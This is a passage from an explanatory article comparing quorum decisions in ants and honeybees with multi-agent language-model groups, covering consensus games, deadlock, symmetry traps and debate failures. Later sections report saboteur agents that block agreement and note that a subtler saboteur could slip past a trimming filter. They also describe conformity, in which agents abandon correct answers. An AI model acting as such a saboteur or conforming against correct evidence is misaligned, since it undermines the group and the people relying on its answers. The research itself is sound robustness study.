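| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Suppose two scouts have mistakenly accepted a poor site. The next visitor has a one in six chance of copying them with the shallow response, but only about one in 600 with the steep one, so the steep response will probably let the mistake die out. But if 15 scouts have made the same mistake, the next ant is more likely to copy it with the steep response (a probability of 0.84) than with the shallow one (0.60).

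A steep response has a similar effect on splitting. If one site has 15 supporters and another has five, an ant visiting the first is about 1.8 times as likely to commit as one visiting the second when *k* = 1, and about 14 times as likely when *k* = 4. A steep response therefore draws the group to one site, but not once both sites are past the threshold. With 20 supporters at one site and 15 at the other, the chances of committing at *k* = 4 are 0.94 and 0.84, and both groups keep growing.

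The numbers above support Sumpter and Pratt's view of quorums as long as the best site passes the threshold well ahead of the others. The formula depends only on how many animals are at a site, not on the site's quality, so the accuracy has to come from whatever brought them there.

### When a quorum protects accuracy

According to *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*, a quorum response helps accuracy because a certain number of animals must separately judge an option suitable. Suppose that 20 scouts inspect each site, and that each one approves a good site 70% of the time and a poor site 30% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that a site reaches the quorum is as follows:

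| Approvals needed | Good site | Poor site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost 100% | 96% |
| 10 | 98% | 5% |
| 16 | 24% | almost 0% |

A quorum of 3 is too low, because the colony accepts nearly every poor site and will probably take whichever site it finds first. A quorum of 16 blocks poor sites but is too high, because it also leaves the colony undecided about three out of four good ones, which is deadlock. The useful range is 30% to 70% of the scouts, as expected from Marshall and colleagues' condition for independent judges.

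If the other 19 scouts copy the first, a good site reaches the quorum 70% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time, whether the quorum is 3, 10 or 16. A higher quorum therefore delays the colony's decision without making it more accurate.

Most groups fall between these extremes. Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental (2026), in *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence*, compare ant colonies with random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. If *M* judgements each have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

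ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*M*

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. With ρ = 0.3, 20 scouts are equivalent to about three independent ones, and 1,000 scouts to only 3.3. The claim that ant colonies and random forests are mathematically the same rests on an idealised model of ants, but the formula holds for any equally correlated judgements, including the round 1 answers of several copies of one language model.

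Real ants seem fairly independent at first. A tandem run influences which site a scout visits, but she inspects it before she recruits anyone else. Recruitment may also matter less than the three steps suggest. In the 44 moves that *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* covers, colonies averaged fewer than one tandem run per move, probably because the new nests were so close that scouts found them without help. But *The influence of the few* describes a stable "oligarchy" of ants that controls the flow of information during moves. If the same few ants lead most of the tandem runs, the others mainly see the sites those few chose.

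Another complication is that encounters measure presence, which includes scouts that are still undecided. Even so, the number of ants in a nest does seem to track its quality reasonably well. In the same 44 moves, colonies could choose between a mediocre nest and one that fluctuated between good and poor. Ants gathered more slowly in the fluctuating nest when it was good a quarter of the time, and faster when it was good half the time.

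This link probably weakens once carrying begins. Carried ants have not judged the site, but a scout who arrives later will bump into them and may take the crowd for a quorum. Pratt also found that ants stop checking for a quorum after they switch to carrying, and keep carrying nestmates to the site even if an experimenter has emptied it. A quorum protects a colony until commitment, after which the individual ant seems locked in. Honeybees stay responsive for longer. Their piping died down when scouts left the box, and in one swarm it also stopped twice when storm clouds gathered, although the box was still crowded.

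### Changing the quorum under time pressure

A colony in danger may not have time to wait for a high quorum. In *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making*, Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2003) had colonies of *T. albipennis* choose a nest in benign and in harsh conditions. In harsh conditions the colonies chose faster and made more mistakes, and scouts switched to carrying at a lower quorum.

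The doubling example shows why a lower quorum reduces accuracy. With a quorum of 3, the good site reaches quorum in 16 minutes and the poor one in 32, so the poor site wins if the ants found it 16 minutes earlier. With a quorum of 10, the poor site needs a head start of 33 minutes to win. The lower quorum saves the colony 17 minutes but halves the head start that a good site can overcome.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the quorum, since harsh conditions may also change how carefully each ant inspects a site. Seeley, Visscher and Passino isolated it in a computer model of a honeybee swarm by varying only the quorum. Low quorums gave fast but often wrong choices, while high ones gave slower and better choices. The best balance between speed and accuracy was at 15 to 20 bees, close to the 10 to 20 at which real scouts start piping. They conclude that natural selection has tuned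 the quorum. The match is suggestive, but the best balance depends on how harmful delay is, which varies with the weather and the bees' supply of honey.

*Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants* points out that the ants' quorum both collects the scouts' opinions and starts the move. A lower quorum therefore saves time both by ending the deliberation sooner and by starting the faster method of transport sooner.

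A colony that hurriedly chooses a poor nest can sometimes move to a better one later. *Anna R Dornhaus*, BIO5's list of the biologist's publications, includes an experiment in which colonies kept surveying other sites after they had settled, and left an intact nest if they found a sufficiently better one. A group can use a low quorum more safely if its decision is reversible and some members keep looking for alternatives.

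### A quorum at two sites

Under these rules, two sites can both reach the quorum. Each ant or bee responds to the site she is visiting, and a honeybee quorum is small compared with the number of scouts. When 15 bees are at a site at one time, about 150 are visiting it overall, and a swarm has several hundred scouts. In a group of five language models, two answers can't both have three supporters if each model backs only one answer. Software that uses quorums can prevent a double quorum by requiring support from more than half the group.

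Low quorums make splits more likely because they leave less time for one site to pull ahead. *Speed-cohesion trade-offs in collective decision making in ants* (2013) treats this loss of cohesion as a drawback of speed, separate from reduced accuracy. A colony that divides between two equally good nests has failed to move as one group, even though it hasn't misjudged their quality. Ants can reunite by carrying nestmates from one nest to the other, which takes time but requires no new kind of behaviour.

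For honeybees a split is more dangerous, because the whole swarm flies at once with a single queen. Seeley and Visscher saw their third swarm split. In the last 20 minutes before take-off, its dancers performed 2,824 waggle runs for one box and 360 for the other, almost eight to one, but both boxes still had many scouts. The swarm took off at 12:04 and formed a cloud on both sides of a building, with some bees towards each box. The larger part moved about 40 metres towards the favoured box and stopped. By 12:15 about half the bees had settled again where they had started, and only about ten had reached the box.

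Scouts then resumed visiting and dancing for both boxes, but this time the favoured box drew far more scouts. At 13:13, a little over an hour after the first attempt, the swarm took off again and moved in.

Seeley and Visscher count three reported cases of a strongly divided swarm taking off, including two that the zoologist Martin Lindauer described in 1955 among 19 swarms. All three stalled in the air and settled again. Two later agreed and moved, but the third lost its queen when it divided and failed completely.

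The bees could avoid this risk by waiting until every dancer agreed, but each scout would then have to keep track of the other dances, which gets harder as the swarm grows. One scout that kept dancing for a poor site could also hold up thousands of bees. With a quorum, the swarm can start warming up while stop signals and the decay of dancing end the remaining disagreement.

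## Language-model groups that never reach agreement

Groups of language models can fail to agree even when no agent has a reason to prefer one option to another, unlike honeybee scouts, which disagree because they have visited different sites. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) showed this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with a game in which the agents only have to settle on the same number.

### Agreeing on a number

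Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. Every round then has four steps:

1. Each agent reads a short summary of the previous round, with the other agents' numbers and part of their reasoning.
2. It proposes a number, gives a public reason, and writes private notes for its next turn.
3. It reads the new proposals and votes to stop or to continue.
4. The game ends if at least two thirds of the agents vote to stop. Otherwise another round begins, up to a limit of 50.

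The group reaches valid consensus if every agent ends with the same number and that number was one of the starting numbers. No number has a higher payoff than any other, and Berdoz and colleagues told the agents that they could adopt another agent's number.

The agents would reach valid consensus every time if each proposed its starting number in round 1, switched to the lowest proposed number in round 2, and then voted to stop. They did not reliably find this simple rule or any other that worked. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without saboteurs ended in valid consensus.

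| Runs without saboteurs | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B with a warning about saboteurs | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B without the warning | 75.4% |

Larger groups probably do worse because every agent has to pick the same number. If each agent independently picks the most popular number 90% of the time, all the agents in a group of four will match in 66% of rounds, compared with only 19% for a group of 16. The measured drop is smaller, perhaps because a group has up to 50 rounds to agree.

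The last two rows compare two versions of the prompt. In one, Berdoz and colleagues warned the agents that some of the others might be malicious, or "Byzantine" in engineering terms. They describe the other version as not mentioning malicious agents, but the prompt in their appendix states that there are none and encourages the agents to trust each other. The gain of 16 points is therefore the difference between a warning and a reassurance. A warned agent can't tell whether a peer with an unusual number is slow or hostile, which may be why the warned groups also took about twice as long to agree.

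### Why the games time out

Most failed games ran out of rounds. Agents rarely stopped on different numbers or on a number that nobody had started with.

The stop vote explains much of this. Berdoz and colleagues instructed the agents to vote for stopping only if everyone was proposing the same number. An agent that follows this instruction votes to continue as long as it sees any disagreement, so a lasting disagreement uses up all 50 rounds. A group of 16 would stop too early only if 11 agents wrongly voted to stop in the same round. The rule guards against premature convergence but reduces liveness, a trade-off that also arises in stopping rules for debates. A lower threshold would end more games, but many of them would end without agreement.

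Saboteurs made the timeouts worse. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four of them to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, even one made valid consensus collapse. Invalid consensus stayed rare, so the saboteurs mostly blocked decisions rather than corrupting them. Blocking is easy under a two-thirds rule. If four of 12 agents are saboteurs who refuse to vote to stop, all eight honest agents have to do so.

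### Discarding extreme values

Computer scientists have known for decades how to make ordinary programs agree despite saboteurs. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, borrowed a filter from that work for a similar number game. It runs in every round:

1. A program sorts the numbers that an agent has received.
2. It deletes the *f* lowest and the *f* highest, where *f* is the number of saboteurs that the group should be able to withstand.
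3. The language model sees only the remaining numbers and proposes its next one.
4. The agent broadcasts this proposal, and the next round begins.

Suppose an agent receives 2, 17, 18, 20, 21, 22 and 49, with 2 and 49 coming from saboteurs. For *f* = 2, the filter removes the two lowest and two highest numbers, leaving 18, 20 and 21. This also removes two honest numbers, 17 and 22. If both saboteurs had proposed low numbers, the same filter would still have removed them. If there are no more than *f* saboteurs, the remaining numbers lie within the range of the honest ones.

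Anand and Pappas used 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Their game is easier in two respects, since it has no stop vote and any shared number counts. In theory, a suitable algorithm can secure agreement if the total number of agents is at least 3*B* + 1, where *B* is the number of saboteurs. Fifteen honest agents should therefore be able to cope with seven. Without a filter, they often failed with far fewer:

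| Saboteurs | Agreement without a filter | Agreement with *f* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, and 70% to 90% of groups agreed in other batches without saboteurs or a filter. The filter's benefit is much clearer when there are saboteurs. Extra time did not make up for the lack of a filter, since no unfiltered group with six saboteurs agreed in 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

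The first row is odd because there were no agents to filter out. But with 15 agents and *f* = 6, each model receives only two or three numbers from the middle of the list, and these are nearly the same for every agent. The sorting program has then done most of the coordinating, and a program that always took the middle number would not need a language model.

The saboteurs in these tests pushed towards 0 or 50, where the filter removes proposals. Anand and Pappas point out that a subtler saboteur could get past the filter by proposing moderate numbers. They also tried a version of the filter for networks in which each agent hears only from its neighbours. On the one dense network they tested, groups agreed so often without the filter that it added little.

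A bigger obstacle for debates is that the filter needs answers with a meaningful order, which diagnoses or plans for software don't have. The filter can also remove the correct answer. In the example from Ruan and colleagues where three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, a filter with *f* = 1 leaves only 17, although 13 is correct.

### Oscillation in a guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a game in which agents can't see each other's choices. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and they don't know the group's size.

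Suppose the target is 84, and ten agents all use the usual method of halving the remaining range:

| Round | Each agent's number | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | too high |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | too low |
| 4 | 9 | 90 | too high |
| 5 | 8 | 80 | too low |

Every agent has now narrowed its search to between 8 and 9. The group would win if six agents chose 8 and four chose 9, for a total of 84, but agents that reason alike all switch at once, so the total jumps between 80 and 90. In Riedl's simulations, identical searchers of this kind solved the game only when the target was divisible by the group size.

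Groups of ten Llama-3.1-8B agents behaved much like the simulation. Most swung between too high and too low, and only 11% succeeded. Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a large Qwen3 model succeeded in 51% to 60% of games. Riedl had told all the agents to start by halving the range, so some of the similarity among the agents came from the instructions.

Making the agents less alike helped some models. When Riedl gave each agent its own persona, with a name, job and personality, the success rate rose from 60% to 75% for Gemini and from 51% to 71% for Qwen3. Personas made no significant difference for GPT-4.1. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choices more random, increased the odds of success by about half.

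Qwen3 agents also got stuck in reasoning loops. An agent would note that "8 was too low but 9 was too high", reread the instructions and start again, without working out that the other agents' numbers had changed too. Some agents recognised that the group was oscillating but still could not settle on a guess. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". The remedy was an extra line in the prompt telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had re-evaluated it more than once.

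### Deadlock over shared resources

Agents can also deadlock when they don't need to agree on anything. In computing, deadlock usually means that programs each hold something another one needs, so none can continue. In the dining philosophers problem, the classic example, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, every fork is in use and nobody can eat.

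Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave language models this problem. At each step an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. With five agents acting at once and no messages, the results were as follows:

| Agents | Episodes that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Random legal actions | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% |
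| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% |

Each row is based on 20 or 30 episodes, so the ranking is rough, and GPT-5.2 may be no worse than random. Still, none of the five models did better than random. The deadlock rates may overstate how often agents would stay stuck, because an episode counts as a deadlock as soon as every fork is in use and no agent has two, even if agents would have put their forks down a moment later.

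With one round of messages before each action, Gemini's deadlock rate fell only from 90% to 86.7%, and Llama's rose to 93.3%. If all five agents announce that they will take the left fork, each learns that there will be a clash, but not who should give way. With three rounds, Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 episodes.

Changing the instructions worked as well as letting the agents talk. Hasan and BusiReddyGari numbered the philosophers from 0 to 4 and told those with even numbers to take the right fork first and those with odd numbers the left. Philosophers 0 and 1 then reach for the same fork, as do 2 and 3. Ties go to the lower number, so philosophers 0, 2 and 4 each get a fork while 1 and 3 wait. At the next step, 2 and 4 find their other fork free and eat. This rule reduced deadlocks to zero, as did a prompt that told agents to sometimes wait a turn or two instead of always grabbing a fork.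 The ordering rule produced 0.73 meals per step, against 0.28 for the waiting prompt. Just asking agents to predict what their neighbours would do cut the deadlock rate to 5%.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested these remedies only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 episodes each. A remedy with no deadlocks in 20 episodes could still have a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%, though that is far below 90%.

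Larger groups failed less often, the opposite of the result in the number game. With ten philosophers, Gemini's deadlock rate dropped to 10%. A circular deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, and agreement in the number game requires every agent's number to match. Both become less likely as the group grows.

Having agents act one at a time eliminated deadlocks for GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of episodes. Its agents waited in about 36% of their actions, and time ran out before they had eaten enough.

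### Identical agents acting at the same moment

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, describe a "symmetry trap" for agents that reason alike, act simultaneously and cannot communicate. Part of it is simple arithmetic. Suppose two agents must choose different targets from a list of *K*, and nothing distinguishes one agent from the other. Both then choose target *k* with the same probability *p*ₖ, and the chance that they collide is

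*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*_K² ≥ 1/*K*

The sum is smallest when all targets are equally likely. With eight targets, the agents will collide at least one time in eight, however capable the model is.

That limit alone would do little harm. In Yuan and colleagues' task, two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, and a target counts only if exactly one agent picks it. Two agents choosing at random would finish in time about 98% of the time. Qwen3.5 agents with identical descriptions finished in 0.7% of episodes at temperature 0 and 11.3% at temperature 1. They picked the same target, collided, and then changed their choices in the same way. Random choice also beat every model in the dining philosophers task, so the main problem in both tasks is that the agents' choices are too similar.

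Labelling the agents can fix this if they are also told to work out a division of labour. When Yuan and colleagues gave that instruction, naming the agents A0 and A1 raised success at temperature 0 to 92.7%, and naming them leader and follower raised it to 100%. In one version of the task without the instruction, no pair labelled leader and follower succeeded at temperature 0.

Similarity helps when agents must choose the same thing. In another version of the task, a target counts only if both agents pick it together. Agents with a standard reasoning prompt succeeded in 96.7% of these episodes when both saw the targets in the same order. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the list for one agent, success fell to zero. In the version where agents had to pick different targets, the same change raised success from 40.7% to 94.7%.

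Berdoz and colleagues' agents are in a similar position to the pair with mismatched lists. They need to match, but each starts from a different number, and none stands out as the one to move to. Two agents holding 10 and 20 could each adopt the other's number at the same moment and be no closer to agreement. Identical reasoning is therefore too simple an explanation for all these cases. In each, agents move at the same time without a shared rule for breaking ties.

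Honeybees break ties by chance once their stop signals are strong enough, and software can use chance more directly. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which every agent shares a random string of bits, and the order of the strings decides who does what. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes agents that share a limited resource. They overload it at a predictable rate if each decides independently at random whether to use it, but they tend to use it all at once if they reason alike from the same history.

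Mixing models may not make agents differ much, because different models often make the same choice. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with a Gemini model on 95.4% of 240 decisions in a game about forming conventions. When Yuan and colleagues replaced one of two Qwen3.5 agents with Gemma 4, success at picking different targets rose only from 40.7% to 53.3% under the standard reasoning prompt.

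### Whether stronger models avoid the problem

The 41.6% from the number game is an average over two small models, and the larger one did four times as well as the smaller. It is weak evidence of how current frontier models would do. Evidence on newer models comes from other games and is mixed.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play single-round games without messages. They told each copy that the other player was the same model. A score of 0 matches a standard game-theory baseline for players who can't coordinate, 1 is the best possible joint result and −1 is the worst. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 both when the players had to choose the same action and when they had to choose different ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible result in five of seven types of game. Several small open models scored below −0.5 when the players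 had to choose different actions.

GPT-5.6 Luna's success at choosing differently is surprising because, in the simplest such game, two players who choose between two actions with the same probabilities differ at most half the time, no better than the baseline. Something probably distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no index to break the tie, but they also report querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and a capable model could use those numbers. If so, the result fits with the effect of labels in Yuan and colleagues' task. Small models did much worse in games between two teams of two or three agents each. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two frontier models in those games because of the cost.

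*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. In one of its games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Since they have never agreed on what the light means, the sensible choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees a net 5 points.

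Frontier models often used the light anyway. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro turned it on to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 read it as a dog. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases by default, but in only about 5% when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. It seems to have assumed that a copy would share its idea of the natural signal, but its own choices were too inconsistent for that to work. These pairs fail through misunderstanding rather than deadlock, but they too lack a shared rule for choosing between equally good options.

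Newer models did not improve steadily. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions helped more consistently, reducing failures in five of nine games for GPT-5.2 and in six for Grok 4.1 Fast. But it also made agents too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention as they played.

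## Language-model debates that agree on a wrong answer

Unlike the number games, debates about factual questions rarely time out, because a vote or a moderator supplies an answer even when the agents still disagree. The bigger risk is that the answer is wrong. Pitre and colleagues collected transcripts of failed debates and tried to work out where each one went wrong.

### 3,211 failed debates

The researchers ran 7,300 debates on eight sets of questions covering medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge, programming and problems that require combining several facts. The agents ran on open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, none of them a 2026 frontier model. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 debates. The researchers excluded those that ended after one round, because the agents had not yet influenced one another, and 3,211 remained.

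They labelled the transcripts in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4-nano read each transcript and summarised what had gone wrong, with three to eight short tags and the evidence for each.
2. It sorted the tags into six broad categories that the researchers had chosen, such as reasoning errors and consensus errors.
3. A clustering program grouped the tags that fitted nowhere, and GPT-4.1-mini suggested new labels for some of these groups.
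4. Each transcript received every label that applied to it.

Three people also labelled 200 of the transcripts. The automatic labels matched their agreed labels about as well as the people matched one another.

Premature convergence, termed "premature consensus" in the study, appeared in 1,913 of the failed debates (60%). Oscillation appeared in 834 (26%), and some debates had both. In 571 debates, an early answer or a dominant agent set the group's course, and later rounds did not change it. In 1,993 cases, an agent offered a correction or a different reading of the question, but the group kept its original mistake.

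### Failed and successful debates compared

These counts alone can't show that premature consensus causes wrong answers, because it might be just as common in debates that end well. Pitre and colleagues therefore labelled 500 successful debates too, leaving out programming:

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong reading after a correction | 8% | 60% |
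| Reasoning errors | 35% | 35% |
| Errors in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Agents made reasoning mistakes equally often in failed and successful debates, which suggests that successful groups differ mainly in how they handle their mistakes. But the first two gaps are probably overstated. For the failed debates, the labelling model was told that the answer was wrong and had to explain why. For the successful ones, it wasn't told the outcome and was allowed to list no errors.

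A smaller sample from the same study avoids this problem. It contains 152 pairs of debates, each pair on the same question, with one debate ending in a correct answer and the other in an incorrect one. The labelling model was not told which was which. It labelled 134 of the 304 debates as showing premature consensus, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. This is plausible because agents that copy one another without checking will also copy correct answers. The sample includes only questions that some groups answered correctly and others did not, so it can't rule out a difference on other questions. Still, the even split is a good reason not to read the 71% and 20% as the effect of agreeing too early.

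### The first exchange

Round 2, when agents first see one another's answers, had the most errors. Individual reasoning errors became less common and consensus errors more common. Most new errors in later rounds were failures to correct earlier ones. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since agents can't follow the group before they have seen its answers. Later rounds also had fewer chances for error, because every debate in the collection had a round 2 but fewer lasted until round 4 or 5.

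*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) provides cleaner evidence because it relies on answer keys instead of labels. In each debate, three copies of a model answered a multiple-choice question separately and then debated it for three rounds. Of 6,925 debates, 253 collapsed, meaning that they started with a correct majority and ended with a wrong one. Nearly all the collapses involved small models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini. The correct majority was first lost in the first round in 149 cases, in the second in 47 and in the third in 57. The first round was therefore the riskiest, but about four in ten collapses began later.

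### What happens to a correct minority

A debate is most useful when one or two agents have the right answer and the rest do not, because a majority vote would get the question wrong. Pitre and colleagues counted how often such a minority prevailed and how often it lost, as a share of all debates:

| Questions | Minority prevailed | Minority lost |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 9.9% | 12.3% |
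| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| MuSiQue (combining facts) | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| FinQA (finance) | 6.2% | 16.3% |
| Ethics | 1.9% | 28.8% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Correct minorities won about 45% of the time on HotpotQA but only 6% of the time on the ethics questions. The ethics questions require a binary judgement, so a lone agent may have little evidence to prove the others wrong. Correct minorities also won less often in larger groups, in 41% of cases with three agents, 22% with five and 12% with seven. Some decline is expected, since a lone agent faces two opponents in a group of three and six in a group of seven.

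Even so, 21% of debates overall went from a wrong majority to a correct answer, while 4% went from a correct majority to a wrong answer. The recovery rate was by far the highest on MedQA, at 56% of debates. Pitre and colleagues attribute this to more evidence-based discussion.

The MedQA figure is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. Only 7% of those debates began with a correct majority, which is worse than guessing among four or five options. In almost all of the recoveries, no agent had given the correct answer in round 1. About half of MedQA debates included an agent that gave no usable answer, usually because it reasoned about the question without choosing an option. Much of the recovery therefore probably came from agents, or the moderator, supplying a missing answer. The HotpotQA result is more convincing. In that case, 25% of debates recovered and 5% went wrong, and in many of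 the recoveries one agent had been right from the start.

### What changed the failure rate

Pitre and colleagues ran the same questions through setups that differed in only one design choice. Retrieval, which gave agents supporting passages to read, made by far the biggest difference. It roughly halved failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a drop of 38 points (95% confidence interval 33 to 44). Agents without passages had to answer from memory, so their main problem was probably missing information. With retrieval, fewer debates reached premature consensus, but it occurred in a larger share of the debates that still failed.

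Increasing the number of agents from three to seven changed the kinds of failures more than their frequency. Reasoning errors became rarer, but groups more often overruled a correct minority and less often recovered after an agent gave no answer. Adding a supervisor reduced oscillation but not failures overall. Assigning roles had no detectable effect either. Groups with roles scored 67% to 76% on HotpotQA, compared with 32% to 39% for groups that saw only the question, but one role was an "evidence reader" with access to the supporting text. Most setups used 100 questions, so improvements of a few points could have gone undetected.

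The researchers also trained a program to predict premature consensus one round before it began, using only the agents' answers and stated confidence, for example how evenly the group was split and who had just switched. On the 304 paired debates, the program caught about 92 of the 134 cases (69%) and raised about 62 false alarms, so 60% of its warnings were correct. Its recall was lower than the "very high recall" claimed in the paper's introduction. Overall, it classified about 66% of the debates correctly, compared with about 56% for a program that never gave a warning.

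A much simpler rule, which gives a warning whenever the agents disagree, caught 97% of cases of premature consensus, but only 45% of its warnings were correct. Premature consensus was barely related to wrong answers in this sample, so a warning of it does not indicate that the answer is wrong.

### Debate compared with private revision

A debate gives each agent other agents' arguments, but it also gives it another attempt at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these effects using teams of ten identical agents. Every agent answered a question and revised its answer twice, and then the team voted. What an agent saw when revising depended on the condition:

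- In a debate, it saw its own previous answer and the other nine agents' answers and reasoning.
- In private revision, which the study calls self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer.
- In the unrelated-text condition, it saw its own answer and other agents' reasoning about different problems.

The two tests were GSM-Hard, which consists of word problems with unusually large numbers, and a selection of difficult college-level questions called MMLU-Hard. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

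| Model and test | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated text | Private revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

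Private revision beat debate in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as much text. Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard more than doubled in all three conditions, so the improvement came from the extra attempts and the vote. Reading relevant arguments helped Qwen no more than reading irrelevant ones.

Ministral did worst. In the last round of its GSM-Hard debates, agents that had the correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time. On MMLU-Hard, debate was about 3 points behind private revision when responses were limited to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). The gap was 26 points in an early version of the experiment, but Bertalanič and Fortuna had limited each response to 350 tokens, and by the last round 82% of the debate responses ended before reaching an answer. The GSM-Hard result also used the 350-token limit, but fewer than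 1% of those responses were unreadable.

The study's "modal sycophancy rate" is weaker evidence of conformity than its name suggests. It appears to be the share of agents that gave the most common answer, including those that had held it all along. The rate reached 85.5% for Qwen. In a follow-up with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, it was 95.4%, yet no agent gave up a correct answer in the last round.

The "oracle gap" measures how often a team votes for a wrong answer when at least one agent has the right one. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was 14 to 24 points after debate and 21 to 42 points after private revision, in which agents never talk to each other. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat the gap after debate as a sign that conformity makes teams discard correct answers, but a gap can also arise without conformity. Agents that never talk give a wider range of answers, and among ten agents choosing from four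 options, one will often be right by luck. Debate did narrow that range, and at least one Qwen agent had the right answer to 74% of the MMLU-Hard questions after debate, compared with 88% after private revision.

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with models that reason at length before answering, including Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b. Private revision produced fewer correct answers than debate in all eleven runs, and in seven of them the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

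Ties explain much of the difference. Three agents can easily end up with three different answers, and Li and colleagues counted ties as wrong. Scored this way, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate across twelve multiple-choice settings. When ties were given the average score of a random tie-break, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points in favour of private revision. Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from ending deadlocks. Bertalanič and Fortuna used ten agents and broke ties by stated confidence, so debate probably had less to add.

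### Groups of unequal models

Identical agents tend to make the same mistakes, so mixing models might help. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which were strong, middling and weak on the tests used. They compared a majority vote before any discussion with a vote after two rounds of debate. Across ten kinds of group and three tests, accuracy fell in 21 comparisons and rose in nine. Some of the changes, in percentage points, were:

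| Group | Common-sense questions | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Wynn and colleagues conclude that a weak agent can lower a group's performance even when stronger agents outnumber it. The results for groups of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent support this well. The evidence is weaker for groups of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent, whose scores dropped by about the margin of error. Groups with one of each model did better on two of the three tests after debating, perhaps because the strongest model started in the minority and persuaded the others.

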